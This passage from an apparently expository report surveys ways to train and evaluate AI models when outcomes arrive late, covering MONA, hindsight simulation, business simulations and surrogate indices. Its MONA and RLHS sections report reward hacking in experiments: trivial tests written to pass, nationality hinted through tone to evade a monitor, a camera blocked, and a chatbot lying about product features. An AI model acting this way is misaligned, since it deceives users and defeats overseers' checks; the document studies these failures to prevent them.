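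Engagement can also be negatively correlated with quality from the start, as many of Cunningham and colleagues' participants had found. Cunningham and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg's observation that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. In such cases, a system that ranks by predicted engagement will tend to select the content for which engagement is a misleading early signal of quality.

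Bing's engineers dealt with this by splitting the early signal into parts. A bug had shown some users very poor results, which raised distinct queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, wrote the monthly number of queries as

users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether people are leaving the service. More sessions per user is usually a good sign, because satisfied people come back, but more queries per session often means people are struggling. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend increasing sessions per user, and reducing queries per session only if people still complete their tasks.

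Even sessions per user was misleading for the first three days of the experiment with degraded results. But the share of queries after which the user clicked on a result and stayed for more than 30 seconds fell as soon as the results got worse. A developer who had chosen that signal wouldn't have needed to wait two weeks.

The coding company could look for a signal of the same kind. After each fix, it could make a payment fail on purpose and check that the software raises an alert. The check would take minutes, and the edit that discards errors would fail it. But the company would first have to know that errors might go unreported. It learns that only in the fourth month.

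## Training without the late outcome by transfer, foresight or simulation

A developer can also try to train without the late outcome. One way is to train on short tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to long ones. Another is to reward actions that a judge expects to turn out well. A third is to simulate an action's consequences and show them to an evaluator before asking for a rating.

### Training on short tasks

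The best reason to expect short tasks to help is that many failures in long work come from ordinary incompetence. A coding assistant that loses track of which function reports a failed payment will write bugs that surface months later. Exercises that a program can score in seconds might teach it to keep track, and late outcomes would then improve without anyone measuring them. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term *horizon generalization* for this property, where getting better at reaching nearby goals also makes a policy better at reaching distant ones.

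In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tried this with school mathematics by joining word problems into chains, where each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10 for 50 minutes, which sets the price of a wallet at $100. The wallet's buyer still needs $5, which sets the length of a letter at 5 pages. The final answer is the number of pages somebody writes in a year (1,040). The method requires no new problems, and nobody has to mark the steps because a program checks only the final answer.

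They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. For comparison, they trained one version only on single problems and another only on five-problem chains, each with the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of chains that each version solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
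|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve about 69% of pairs. The original model solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, and write the chance of still being right after step *j* as

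*s*_j = *p* · σ_j · *s*_(j−1)

where *p* is the model's reliability on a single problem and σ_j is its reliability at carrying the work forward to step *j*. On this model, the figures in the table put σ₂ at 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after training on gradually longer chains. So practice on single problems made the model better at single problems and did nothing for the skill of joining them.

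Training only on long chains fails because the model too rarely earns a reward. If it gets each step right half the time, it earns a reward on one in 32 attempts at a five-step chain and about one in a million at a twenty-step chain. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when training uses only full-length chains, but only polynomially when training lengthens the chains gradually.

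Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic and from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so that gain amounts to between one and two more correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly on geometry (3.7% to 2.6%) and on a task about the Game of Life (76.2% to 74.9%).

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of task length by building tasks that use the same rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions they require. Greater length alone made training unstable, because the model had trouble finding successful sequences of actions and it was hard to determine which actions had mattered. Bundling several actions into one and breaking the goal into subgoals helped, in experiments that covered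 Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation. Models trained on the shortened versions also did better on longer versions they had not practised.

Skill on short tasks doesn't always transfer to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to complete every four-step task by imitating correct examples, but then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Even when given a correct history of earlier steps, it chose the right next action only about half the time on the sixteen-step tasks. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, so the result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues. It is consistent with the failure of single-problem training in *h1*, and developers should probably include tasks of several lengths in training.

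All of these experiments lengthen the chain of steps but not the wait for consequences. A program can score a chain of eight word problems as soon as the model finishes writing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates several measures of a task's length, including the number of steps, the elapsed time and the number of changes to the outside world. In its running example, an agent takes 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two change anything outside. It renames an account and sends a message to the wrong person. Practice on long chains could make such mistakes rarer, but it can't teach a model how much a misdirected message matters unless some training task includes the damage.

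The edit that discards errors is a similar case, since it is a single short step that an assistant with perfect memory for intermediate values could still write. Transfer should reduce the late defects that come from losing track, but there is no evidence that it helps with defects that come from not knowing what a change will do later.

### Judging the work before its consequences

People often trust a plan before seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and the plan for unfolding them were well understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organisation Ought, use this example to argue that developers should supervise the process (whether each step is sound) instead of the outcome.

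Their first reason is that long tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or making policy, offer few usable outcomes, so a method that relies on outcomes will mostly improve AI at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Their second is that a capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to raise the measure without improving the outcome.

In their example of a business adviser, a developer could train the AI on investment returns, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining them. A compromise would let the supervisor narrow the choice to a few equally sensible options and use a prediction of long-term returns to pick between them.

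Process supervision depends on breaking a long task into short pieces that a person can judge separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this the fundamental problem, and they concede that training a whole system on its results almost always works better, at least on the measure in question. In both vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced earlier, carefully structured ones. This is a serious point against process supervision, but it has less force when results take five years to arrive, because a competitor can't train on them quickly either.

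### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action *a*_i in situation *s*_i is the one that maximises

*r*(*s*_i, *a*_i) + E[ Σ_(j>i) γ^(j−i) *r*(*s*_j, *a*_j) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards, discounted if the factor γ is below 1. Because of the second term, training strengthens an early action that leads to a high reward later, whether or not anyone understands how.

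MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the second term and adds a judgement:

*r*^I(*s*_i, *a*_i) + *r*^A(*s*_i, *a*_i)

Here *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is *foresight approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but must score the action without seeing what it led to. The policy can still learn to take steps that prepare for the future, if the overseer expects them to be useful.

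Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so an easy set and a thorough set each score 1. The model's code then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the share of tests passed to the grader's score, which credits the easy tests with 2 and the thorough ones with 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA counts only the grader's score for the tests, so both sets get 1 and training favors neither.

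Farquhar and colleagues set up this situation and two others, and trained models both ways with the same rewards. Two of the three were language tasks with two steps each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The third was a simple game on a grid.

| Task | Available trick | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Write correct tests that are trivial to pass | High measured reward, but poor code on held-out tests | Lower measured reward, but better code on held-out tests |
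| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide | Hint at nationality in the summary | A score that is impossible without using nationality | About the best score possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two | Blocks the camera when rewards far ahead count | Pushes in one box |

In the loan data, nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, and both models soon avoided nearly all penalties. But the model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but emphasised how little money was left over when an English teacher had the same finances. When Farquhar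 and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, that model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

In the box game, each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. Blocking the camera therefore increases the total reward whenever the second box takes fewer than 100 extra steps, but only if training counts rewards that far ahead. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a range long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

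These are small demonstrations that the researchers designed to contain a trick. For the programming task, they told Gemini it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The argument from incentives is more general than the experiments, because an action can't earn credit for later rewards if the objective leaves them out.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent cheating, and none of the three tasks has an outcome that takes months to arrive. But MONA also removes the wait for late outcomes, because the overseer's approval is available as soon as they have looked at the action.

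### Limits of the overseer's foresight

The drawback of MONA is that the model gets no reward for a good idea whose value the overseer can't see. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. They argue that a MONA model can still outperform people, which is plausible because an overseer can often recognise a good step without being able to think of it. But a model that trains on real outcomes can discover things nobody would have approved, including some very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

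MONA also doesn't prevent a model from taking a single action that looks better than it is. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect than multi-step cheating, and advise developers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

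Another objection, from Ngo (2020), is that a model might acquire long-term aims even if every training reward covers a single step, for example from the character its developers gave it. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo and accept this point. MONA stops reinforcement learning from encouraging long-term schemes, but it can't guarantee that a model has none.

For the coding company, MONA could fail on a single edit. A senior engineer could give each edit a lower score the more trouble she expects it to cause. If she realises that discarding errors will hide failed payments, she will give that edit a low score on the day the assistant writes it. If she doesn't realise this, she will approve the edit, and MONA will give no protection.

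She would also be slow. At five minutes per edit, a batch of 1,280 rollouts, as in the tool-use run, would take her about 107 hours. Farquhar and colleagues suggest training a model to predict approval, which is affordable, but then the policy can exploit that model's mistakes as well as hers. They would also allow very costly approval, such as prediction markets or whole research projects, as long as it doesn't use the real results of the action. (Whether old outcomes may inform the overseer is a separate question.)

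Letting the model explain its action first would help an engineer who might otherwise not see the reason for it, but the model could also use the explanation to talk her into approving a bad edit.

### Showing the evaluator what happened next

The main concern in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is that a model can influence its evaluator's predictions. When a customer rates a chatbot's shopping advice, the rating depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and that expectation depends on what the chatbot said. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

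They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *U* be the customer's utility from everything that happens afterwards, and *s* the true state of the world, such as whether a television really has the resolution the customer wants. Then

foresight value = E[*U*], with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = E[*U*], with *s* drawn from a simulator's model of the world

In both cases, the conversation can influence what the customer does next. It can also raise the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs, without changing anything about the television. The hindsight value avoids this problem as long as the simulator doesn't take the conversation as input.

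*Hindsight simulation* applies this idea by showing the evaluator simulated consequences before asking for a rating. In the marketplace task, it works as follows.

1. The software draws a product category and three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the full list of features and the customer can't.
2. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot and buys one option or nothing.
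3. The simulator shows the customer how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and says which was better.
5. Training makes responses like the better one more likely.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. Liang and colleagues measured the result of both methods with a formula for true utility:

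- *U* = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- *U* = −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement
- *U* = (lowest price of an option that meets the requirement) / (price paid) if it does

A customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 therefore gets 0.8.

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the utility is 0. A dishonest chatbot says the first television has it, and the customer is 90% convinced. If the customer also thinks this television is the cheapest suitable option, they expect a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it when they rate the chatbot, but the real utility is −1. The lie therefore scores 0.8 higher than the honest answer on immediate feedback and 1 lower on feedback given after the purchase.

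The trained models behaved much like this. In one example, a version of the open model Llama 2 trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said none of the options had it.

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell, ending below zero, which means the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight simulation, both rose, and utility ended above zero. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. Training with hindsight simulation in the marketplace setting also made models more truthful on general benchmarks unrelated to shopping, whereas training on immediate feedback made them less truthful than before.

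In the main experiments, another language model simulated both the customer and the world. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, and hindsight training improved the participants' utility and satisfaction. This makes it less likely that the benefit depended on quirks of the simulated customer. Still, the outcome of a purchase is unusually easy to simulate when a table lists every feature of the product.

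### When an inaccurate simulator is good enough

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose it gets the resolution of a television wrong with probability *e*, whatever the chatbot has said. If all suitable options cost the same, buying an unsuitable television then scores, on average,

(1 − *e*)(−1) + *e*(1) = 2*e* − 1

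and buying a suitable one scores 1 − 2*e*. With an error rate of 20%, the scores are −0.6 and 0.6. Buying nothing scores 0, so the honest answer still wins when no television is suitable, and it keeps winning until *e* reaches 50%. The chatbot can't reduce the penalty with a more confident claim, because its claims don't affect the simulator's error.

This protection fails if the simulator's prompt includes the conversation. A language model given the statement "the first television has 8K resolution" may well simulate a satisfied customer. Developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt, but that is harder when the conversation contains facts the simulator needs, such as the user's description of a problem at work.

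It also fails to produce good advice when the simulator is consistently wrong about one kind of action. If the company's simulator never included a failed payment, every edit that discards errors would turn out well in simulation. Training would then reward the assistant for a harmful habit, even though it had no incentive to mislead anybody.

Farquhar and colleagues found another problem with simulation. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with a frozen copy of a model, which read the summary and made the decision, and they used the result as the reward for the summary. The policy again learned to hint at nationality through tone, even though it had no future self to cooperate with, because the frozen model responded to the hints. A chatbot could similarly learn phrases that make one particular simulated customer choose well but might not work on people.

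For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight approval for future systems with superhuman abilities, and would deal with flattery by other means. Liang and colleagues have the better case for present-day advice, because the failure they measured is a single misleading answer, which MONA alone does nothing to prevent. The objection is much stronger for an agent that takes many actions before anyone rates it, since each step gives it another chance to exploit the simulator.

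### Simulating a whole quarter

Bansal and colleagues built a simulation of this longer kind, in which an agent runs a produce wholesaler for 90 simulated days. The run takes only as long as the agent needs to play it, so the profit at the end can serve as the reward. In November 2026, they reported how well 16 models handled the delayed effects.

Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, and its own notes are its only record of earlier days. It can search the business records, compare suppliers and place orders. It can also protect customers by paying for *cover*, which fills any gap in a restaurant's order with local produce at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Restaurants that react to short deliveries cut their orders by two-thirds after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short.

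The 18 tasks place each of six businesses under three conditions. Customers don't react to short deliveries in one condition but do in the other two, and in one of those two the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable after three weeks. The agent sees the same information on the first day in all three, so it can identify the condition only from what happens later.

Across 859 scored runs, three of the 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and the weakest lost $8,667. A program that follows the practices of experienced wholesalers made $10,795.

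Bansal and colleagues looked for the reason in the notes and actions of nine of the models. In 69 of the 323 quarters with customers who react (21.4%), the agents wrote that their own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. In only 12 of the 323 (3.7%) did they also extend cover to all six customers within three mornings of writing it. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 runs and acted in time in none.

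The 3.7% makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because an agent that protected every customer from the start had no later change to make. Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by day 14. But the same gap appeared in ordinary stock decisions. Agents wrote a demand forecast in 136 cases, and in 107 of those they stocked less than 60% of what they had forecast. When Bansal and colleagues replayed some stock shortages and placed the orders the agents' notes had called for, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

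A correct diagnosis would therefore have been a poor early signal for a developer to reward. It is easy to check on the day an agent writes it, but most of the agents that wrote one did not act on it in time.

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the late outcome itself. They restored the simulator to a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an old run and let the model finish the quarter four times. Each attempt earned 1 if it made more profit than the old run and 0 otherwise. All the attempts shared the same history and the same random events, so differences in profit came from the decisions made after that morning. The weight of each attempt in the update was

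*A* = (*R* − *R̄*) / *R̄*

where *R* is the attempt's reward and *R̄* is the average of the four. If one attempt in four succeeded, it got a weight of +3 and the others got −1. If all four succeeded or all four failed, the model learned nothing from that morning.

After only four updates, in a test on a business it hadn't seen, the model withdrew protection from customers about once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. The model recognised that empty shelves were hiding demand about as often after training (85.6%) as before (84.7%), so training seems to have improved its actions more than its ability to notice hidden demand.

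The effect on profit is unclear. The trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter. That was $1,489 less than it lost before training, but the standard error was $1,133, so the difference could easily be chance. Because it protected its customers and kept too little stock, the model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 90% of the trained model's emergency spending came when it could have bought from wholesalers on credit.

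Bansal and colleagues based parts of the simulator on public sales data and consulted wholesalers about how the business works. But they kept only the delayed effects that did measurable damage. Success in the simulator would show that an agent can learn to deal with such effects, though a real restaurant might complain after the first short delivery or change supplier without warning.

### Which method suits which task

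| Task | Most suitable method | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations, or software jobs with a result that a program can check | Transfer from gradually longer tasks | The model mainly lacks the ability to keep track of many steps | It learns nothing about harm that no training task scores |
| Software design, research and planning | Foresight approval | Experts can often say why a step is sound, and nobody can simulate years of use | Experts approve a fault they don't foresee, or reject a good idea they don't understand |
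| Advice on purchases, bookings and courses | Hindsight simulation | The developer has records of the facts that decide whether the advice was good | The simulator picks up false claims from the conversation |
| Buying stock and other repeated operations | Simulation of the whole period | The delayed effects follow rules that the developer can estimate from data | Real customers and suppliers react differently |
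| Advice on careers and relationships | Foresight approval, with little confidence | A simulator would have to invent most of the consequences | Experts' expectations may be wrong, and few follow-ups exist to correct them |

The coding company could combine several of these methods by training the assistant on gradually longer editing jobs, asking engineers to approve designs, and running each edit in a simulated shop where payments sometimes fail.

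## Predicting the late outcome from early signals

The coding company can use its records of changes more than 180 days old to estimate how strongly each same-day signal correlates with later defects. It can then combine the signals into one prediction for each new change, instead of rewarding a single signal.

Economists call this kind of prediction a *surrogate index*. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) work out when it gives the right answer and how large the error can be when it doesn't.

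### Building the index

The method uses two sets of data. The old set contains early signals and late outcomes. The new set contains only early signals, from two groups being compared, such as edits from two versions of a model. Both sets can include background facts that the model can't affect, such as the size of the file.

1. On the old data, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome *Y* from the early signals *S* and the background facts *X*.
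2. Use the formula to predict the outcome of every case in the new data.
3. Average the predictions in each group and subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, the index is

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[ *Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x* ]

with the expectation taken over the old data. If the formula is linear and the groups are random, the estimated effect is simply the change in each signal times its coefficient, added up.

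Suppose the company's old records give this rule (all the numbers in this example are invented):

predicted 180-day defect rate = 0.19 − 0.15 × (share of edits kept) + 0.30 × (share of edits with complaints)

An edit counts as kept if nobody has altered it by the evening. Programmers keep 80% of the current model's edits and complain about 10%, so the predicted defect rate is 0.19 − 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.10, or 10%. The company then sends a random half of all requests to a new model. Programmers keep 84% of its edits and complain about 9%, so on the first day the company can predict a lower defect rate of 9.1% for the new model.

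### Three assumptions

Athey and colleagues make three assumptions under which the difference in predictions equals the real effect. *W* is the group a case belongs to (here, which model wrote the edit), *P* is the dataset the case comes from, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

**No unmeasured confounding.** In the new data, *W* is independent of (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) given *X*, where *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the outcomes a case would have in each group, and *S*(0) and *S*(1) are the signals it would have. Random assignment guarantees this. If programmers chose the model themselves and used the new one for easy jobs, its edits would look better than they are.

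**Surrogacy.** In the new data, *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, which means that once we know an edit's signals and background, knowing which model wrote it doesn't help us predict its defects. The early signals must therefore capture the model's whole effect on defects. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition for clinical trials in 1989.

**Comparability** (*P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*) means that an edit with given signals and background has the same chance of a defect today as in the old records.

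Surrogacy is the easiest assumption to break in the example. Suppose the new model also writes more faults that programmers don't notice, and these raise its true defect rate by two percentage points, to 11.1%. The index shows an improvement of 0.9 points, but the new model is 1.1 points worse than the old one. The index gets the direction of the change wrong whenever these unnoticed faults add more than 0.9 points.

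Athey and colleagues give a formula for this error. Leaving out the background facts, the true effect minus the estimate is

E[ (μ₁(*S*) − μ₀(*S*)) × ρ(*S*)(1 − ρ(*S*)) / (ρ(1 − ρ)) ]

where μ₁(*S*) and μ₀(*S*) are the real defect rates of the new and old models' edits with signals *S*, ρ(*S*) is the share of edits with those signals that came from the new model, and ρ is its share of all edits. The first factor is 0.02 in the example. The second is close to 1, because the two models' signals are so similar that ρ(*S*) stays near one half. The company therefore gets nearly the full two points of error.

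More data wouldn't help. With 10,000 edits from each model, the 95% interval for the predicted change would run from about −1.2 to −0.6 points, if the two signals are independent and the coefficients exact. Counting real defects would give an interval nearly three times as wide, but centred on the true change. Some of the industry experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop had noticed that intervals from an index leave out the chance that the assumptions are wrong, and are often much narrower than those from the real outcome.

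The company can't test the assumptions with these two datasets, because neither records both the model and the late outcome for the same edit. But it can make surrogacy more plausible by adding signals. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. An index that uses only clicks will overrate clickbait, but one that also uses time spent on the seller's website will probably overrate it less. The coding company could usefully add a test that makes a payment fail on purpose, if it has old results from such a test to fit the index on.

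### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group and followed them for nine years (36 quarters). In Riverside county, the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

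Athey and colleagues tested whether they could have predicted this without Riverside's late outcomes. They used data on 13,725 people from three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme there, to fit an index that predicts late outcomes from employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. They then applied the index to Riverside's 4,405 participants and 1,040 controls. The table compares it with a simpler estimate, the programme's effect on employment so far.

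| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the true effect, and the simple estimate was nearly double it. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, which had a large effect at first, but the effect then shrank.

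The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so part of what the index predicted had already been observed. The prediction was also close for the remaining 30 quarters, where the index implies an average effect of 5.0 points and the actual average was 5.3.

The result is weaker evidence that anyone could have trusted the index in advance. With one quarter of data, the index gave about a sixth of the true effect, and that quarter's data would not have revealed the error. Six quarters looks like the right choice because we already know the true effect. The benchmark is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.0 to 8.8 points.

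Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check the assumptions. With one quarter of signals, surrogacy clearly failed, because participants' long-run employment was 5.2 points higher than that of controls with the same signals and background. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than similar people elsewhere. This did little harm to the estimate, probably because a gap that is the same for participants and controls cancels out when we subtract one group's outcome from the other's.

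The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If we drop the surrogacy assumption and keep the other two, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a new job-training programme could use one of them. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) similarly proposes that medical researchers evaluate an index across several trials before using it in place of the clinical outcome. No such library exists for coding assistants, and an index's success in job training is very little evidence that a similar index would work for code.

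### The simple alternative

An *autosurrogate* is the short-run value of the late outcome itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. The middle column of the GAIN table is an example. For the coding company, it would be the number of defects engineers trace to an edit in its first 14 days.

Sigerson and colleagues' participants broadly agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to beat. They were mostly thinking of whether the early measure leads to the same decision as the late one, which explains the apparent conflict with the GAIN result. The GAIN autosurrogate had the right sign in every row of the table, so it was good enough for deciding whether the programme helped at all, but it could have badly misled someone comparing the programme's benefits with its costs. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023)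 also found that a fitted autosurrogate usually agreed with the later result for launch decisions at Netflix.

An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. Participants said managers often need to know why an index moved, and lose trust in an index nobody can explain. For this reason, participants were generally sceptical of complicated indices.

They named four situations where an autosurrogate may do poorly:

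- The outcome has no short-run version. A two-week test can't measure the share of people who use a service at least once a month.
- The outcome is a rare event, such as booking a holiday.
- Revenue and engagement pull against each other, so revenue now is a poor guide to revenue later.
- The product is new, or the change to it is radical.

Late defects have some of the second problem, because few edits cause one in any given fortnight. An early count may still be a decent guide to averages over many edits. In Xia and Miller's data on agents' code, bug fixes after one month pointed in the same direction as bug fixes after six months. But an early count doesn't help with the edit that discards errors, because that edit causes no visible trouble until the fourth month.

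### Old records or old experiments

The company fitted its rule to records in which nobody had deliberately changed the signals. Signals and outcomes in such records can be correlated because something else affects both.

Suppose difficult code leads to both more complaints and more defects, and the company doesn't record difficulty. A new model explains its edits so pleasantly that programmers stop complaining about the difficult ones. Its edits without complaints now include many on difficult code, while the old model's were mostly on easy code. Edits without complaints therefore have a higher defect rate under the new model, and surrogacy fails, even though the new model's code is exactly as good as the old model's. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) makes the general point that a hidden common cause of signal and outcome can break Prentice's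 condition even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome.

Free time causes the same problem for online platforms. People with a lot of it use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so getting someone to use it more this week may not make them any more likely to be using it next year.

Researchers used the 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora to check estimates of long-term effects from observational data. They produced the estimates with several standard methods, including detailed statistical controls, comparisons of the same people over time, and instrumental variables (which use outside influences on the treatment as a substitute for random assignment). According to Sigerson and colleagues, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

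This evidence covers only one service and one kind of change. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on their observational indices were highly correlated with long-term effects, and that the two usually led to the same launch decision. An index fitted on ordinary records can therefore be useful for decisions, but it deserves much less confidence in cases like the coding company's, where the company can't check it.

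The alternative is to fit the index on past experiments. Each experiment is one data point, consisting of its short-run effects and its long-run effect. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Many Hands Make Light Work* with 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, they find the past experiments with the most similar early effects and use only those to fit a line that predicts late effects from early ones.

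This avoids a problem with permanent changes. A customer who gets a new ranking of restaurants on day 1 still gets it on day 40, so the behaviour of the first 20 days can't carry its whole effect. In past experiments the customers also stayed exposed, so the measured late effects already include the continued exposure. (The problem is smaller for a single edit, which the assistant writes only once.)

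Sigerson and colleagues' participants preferred experiments to ordinary records wherever possible, but few platforms have run enough long experiments. Fitting an index takes at least as many experiments as the index has components, and the estimates can be imprecise without many more. When the early effects are small, a simple fit is also biased no matter how many experiments there are, because chance errors in the early and late effects tend to be correlated. The experiments also need to be of the same kind, because an index fitted to notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests. If the coding company compared two models every quarter and waited 180 days for each result, it would have about six finished comparisons after two years, which might be enough to detect a bad index but is too few to fit a good one.

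### Updating as signals arrive

A prediction can be updated after the first day. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) studied how Spotify could learn which new podcasts to recommend. The outcome they used was the number of days on which a listener came back to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. The median show averaged 3.4 such days.

From 200 older shows, they learned how listening on each day goes together with listening on later days. A new show starts with the average prediction, and every day of data moves it. A version with only one update, at the end of the first week, looks like this:

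new estimate = *m* + *C* / (*B* + *V*/*M*) × (*z* − *m*₁)

Here *m* and *m*₁ are the usual 59-day and first-week averages, *z* is the show's own first-week average, and *M* is the number of listeners so far. *B* is the variance of first-week averages between shows, *V* is the variance between listeners, and *C* is the covariance of first-week and 59-day averages across shows.

As an invented example, suppose *m* = 3.6, *m*₁ = 1.0, *B* = 0.04, *V* = 2 and *C* = 0.16, and a show's listeners came back on an average of 1.3 days in the first week. With 100 listeners, the estimate rises from 3.6 to 4.4. With 10,000 listeners, it rises to about 4.8, because the good first week is less likely to be luck.

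In the real data, eight days of listening from a large audience explained half of the variation in shows' long-run averages, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues combined these predictions with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each show from its current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. This way, the system still recommends some shows whose estimates are uncertain but stops recommending those that are clearly poor.

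They tested this over 180 simulated days using real listening records. An algorithm that waited for the full outcome did badly for the first 60 days. One that rewarded only listeners coming back on the second day kept up for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that weren't the best. Their method performed nearly as well as an unrealistic one that received all 60 days of data at once.

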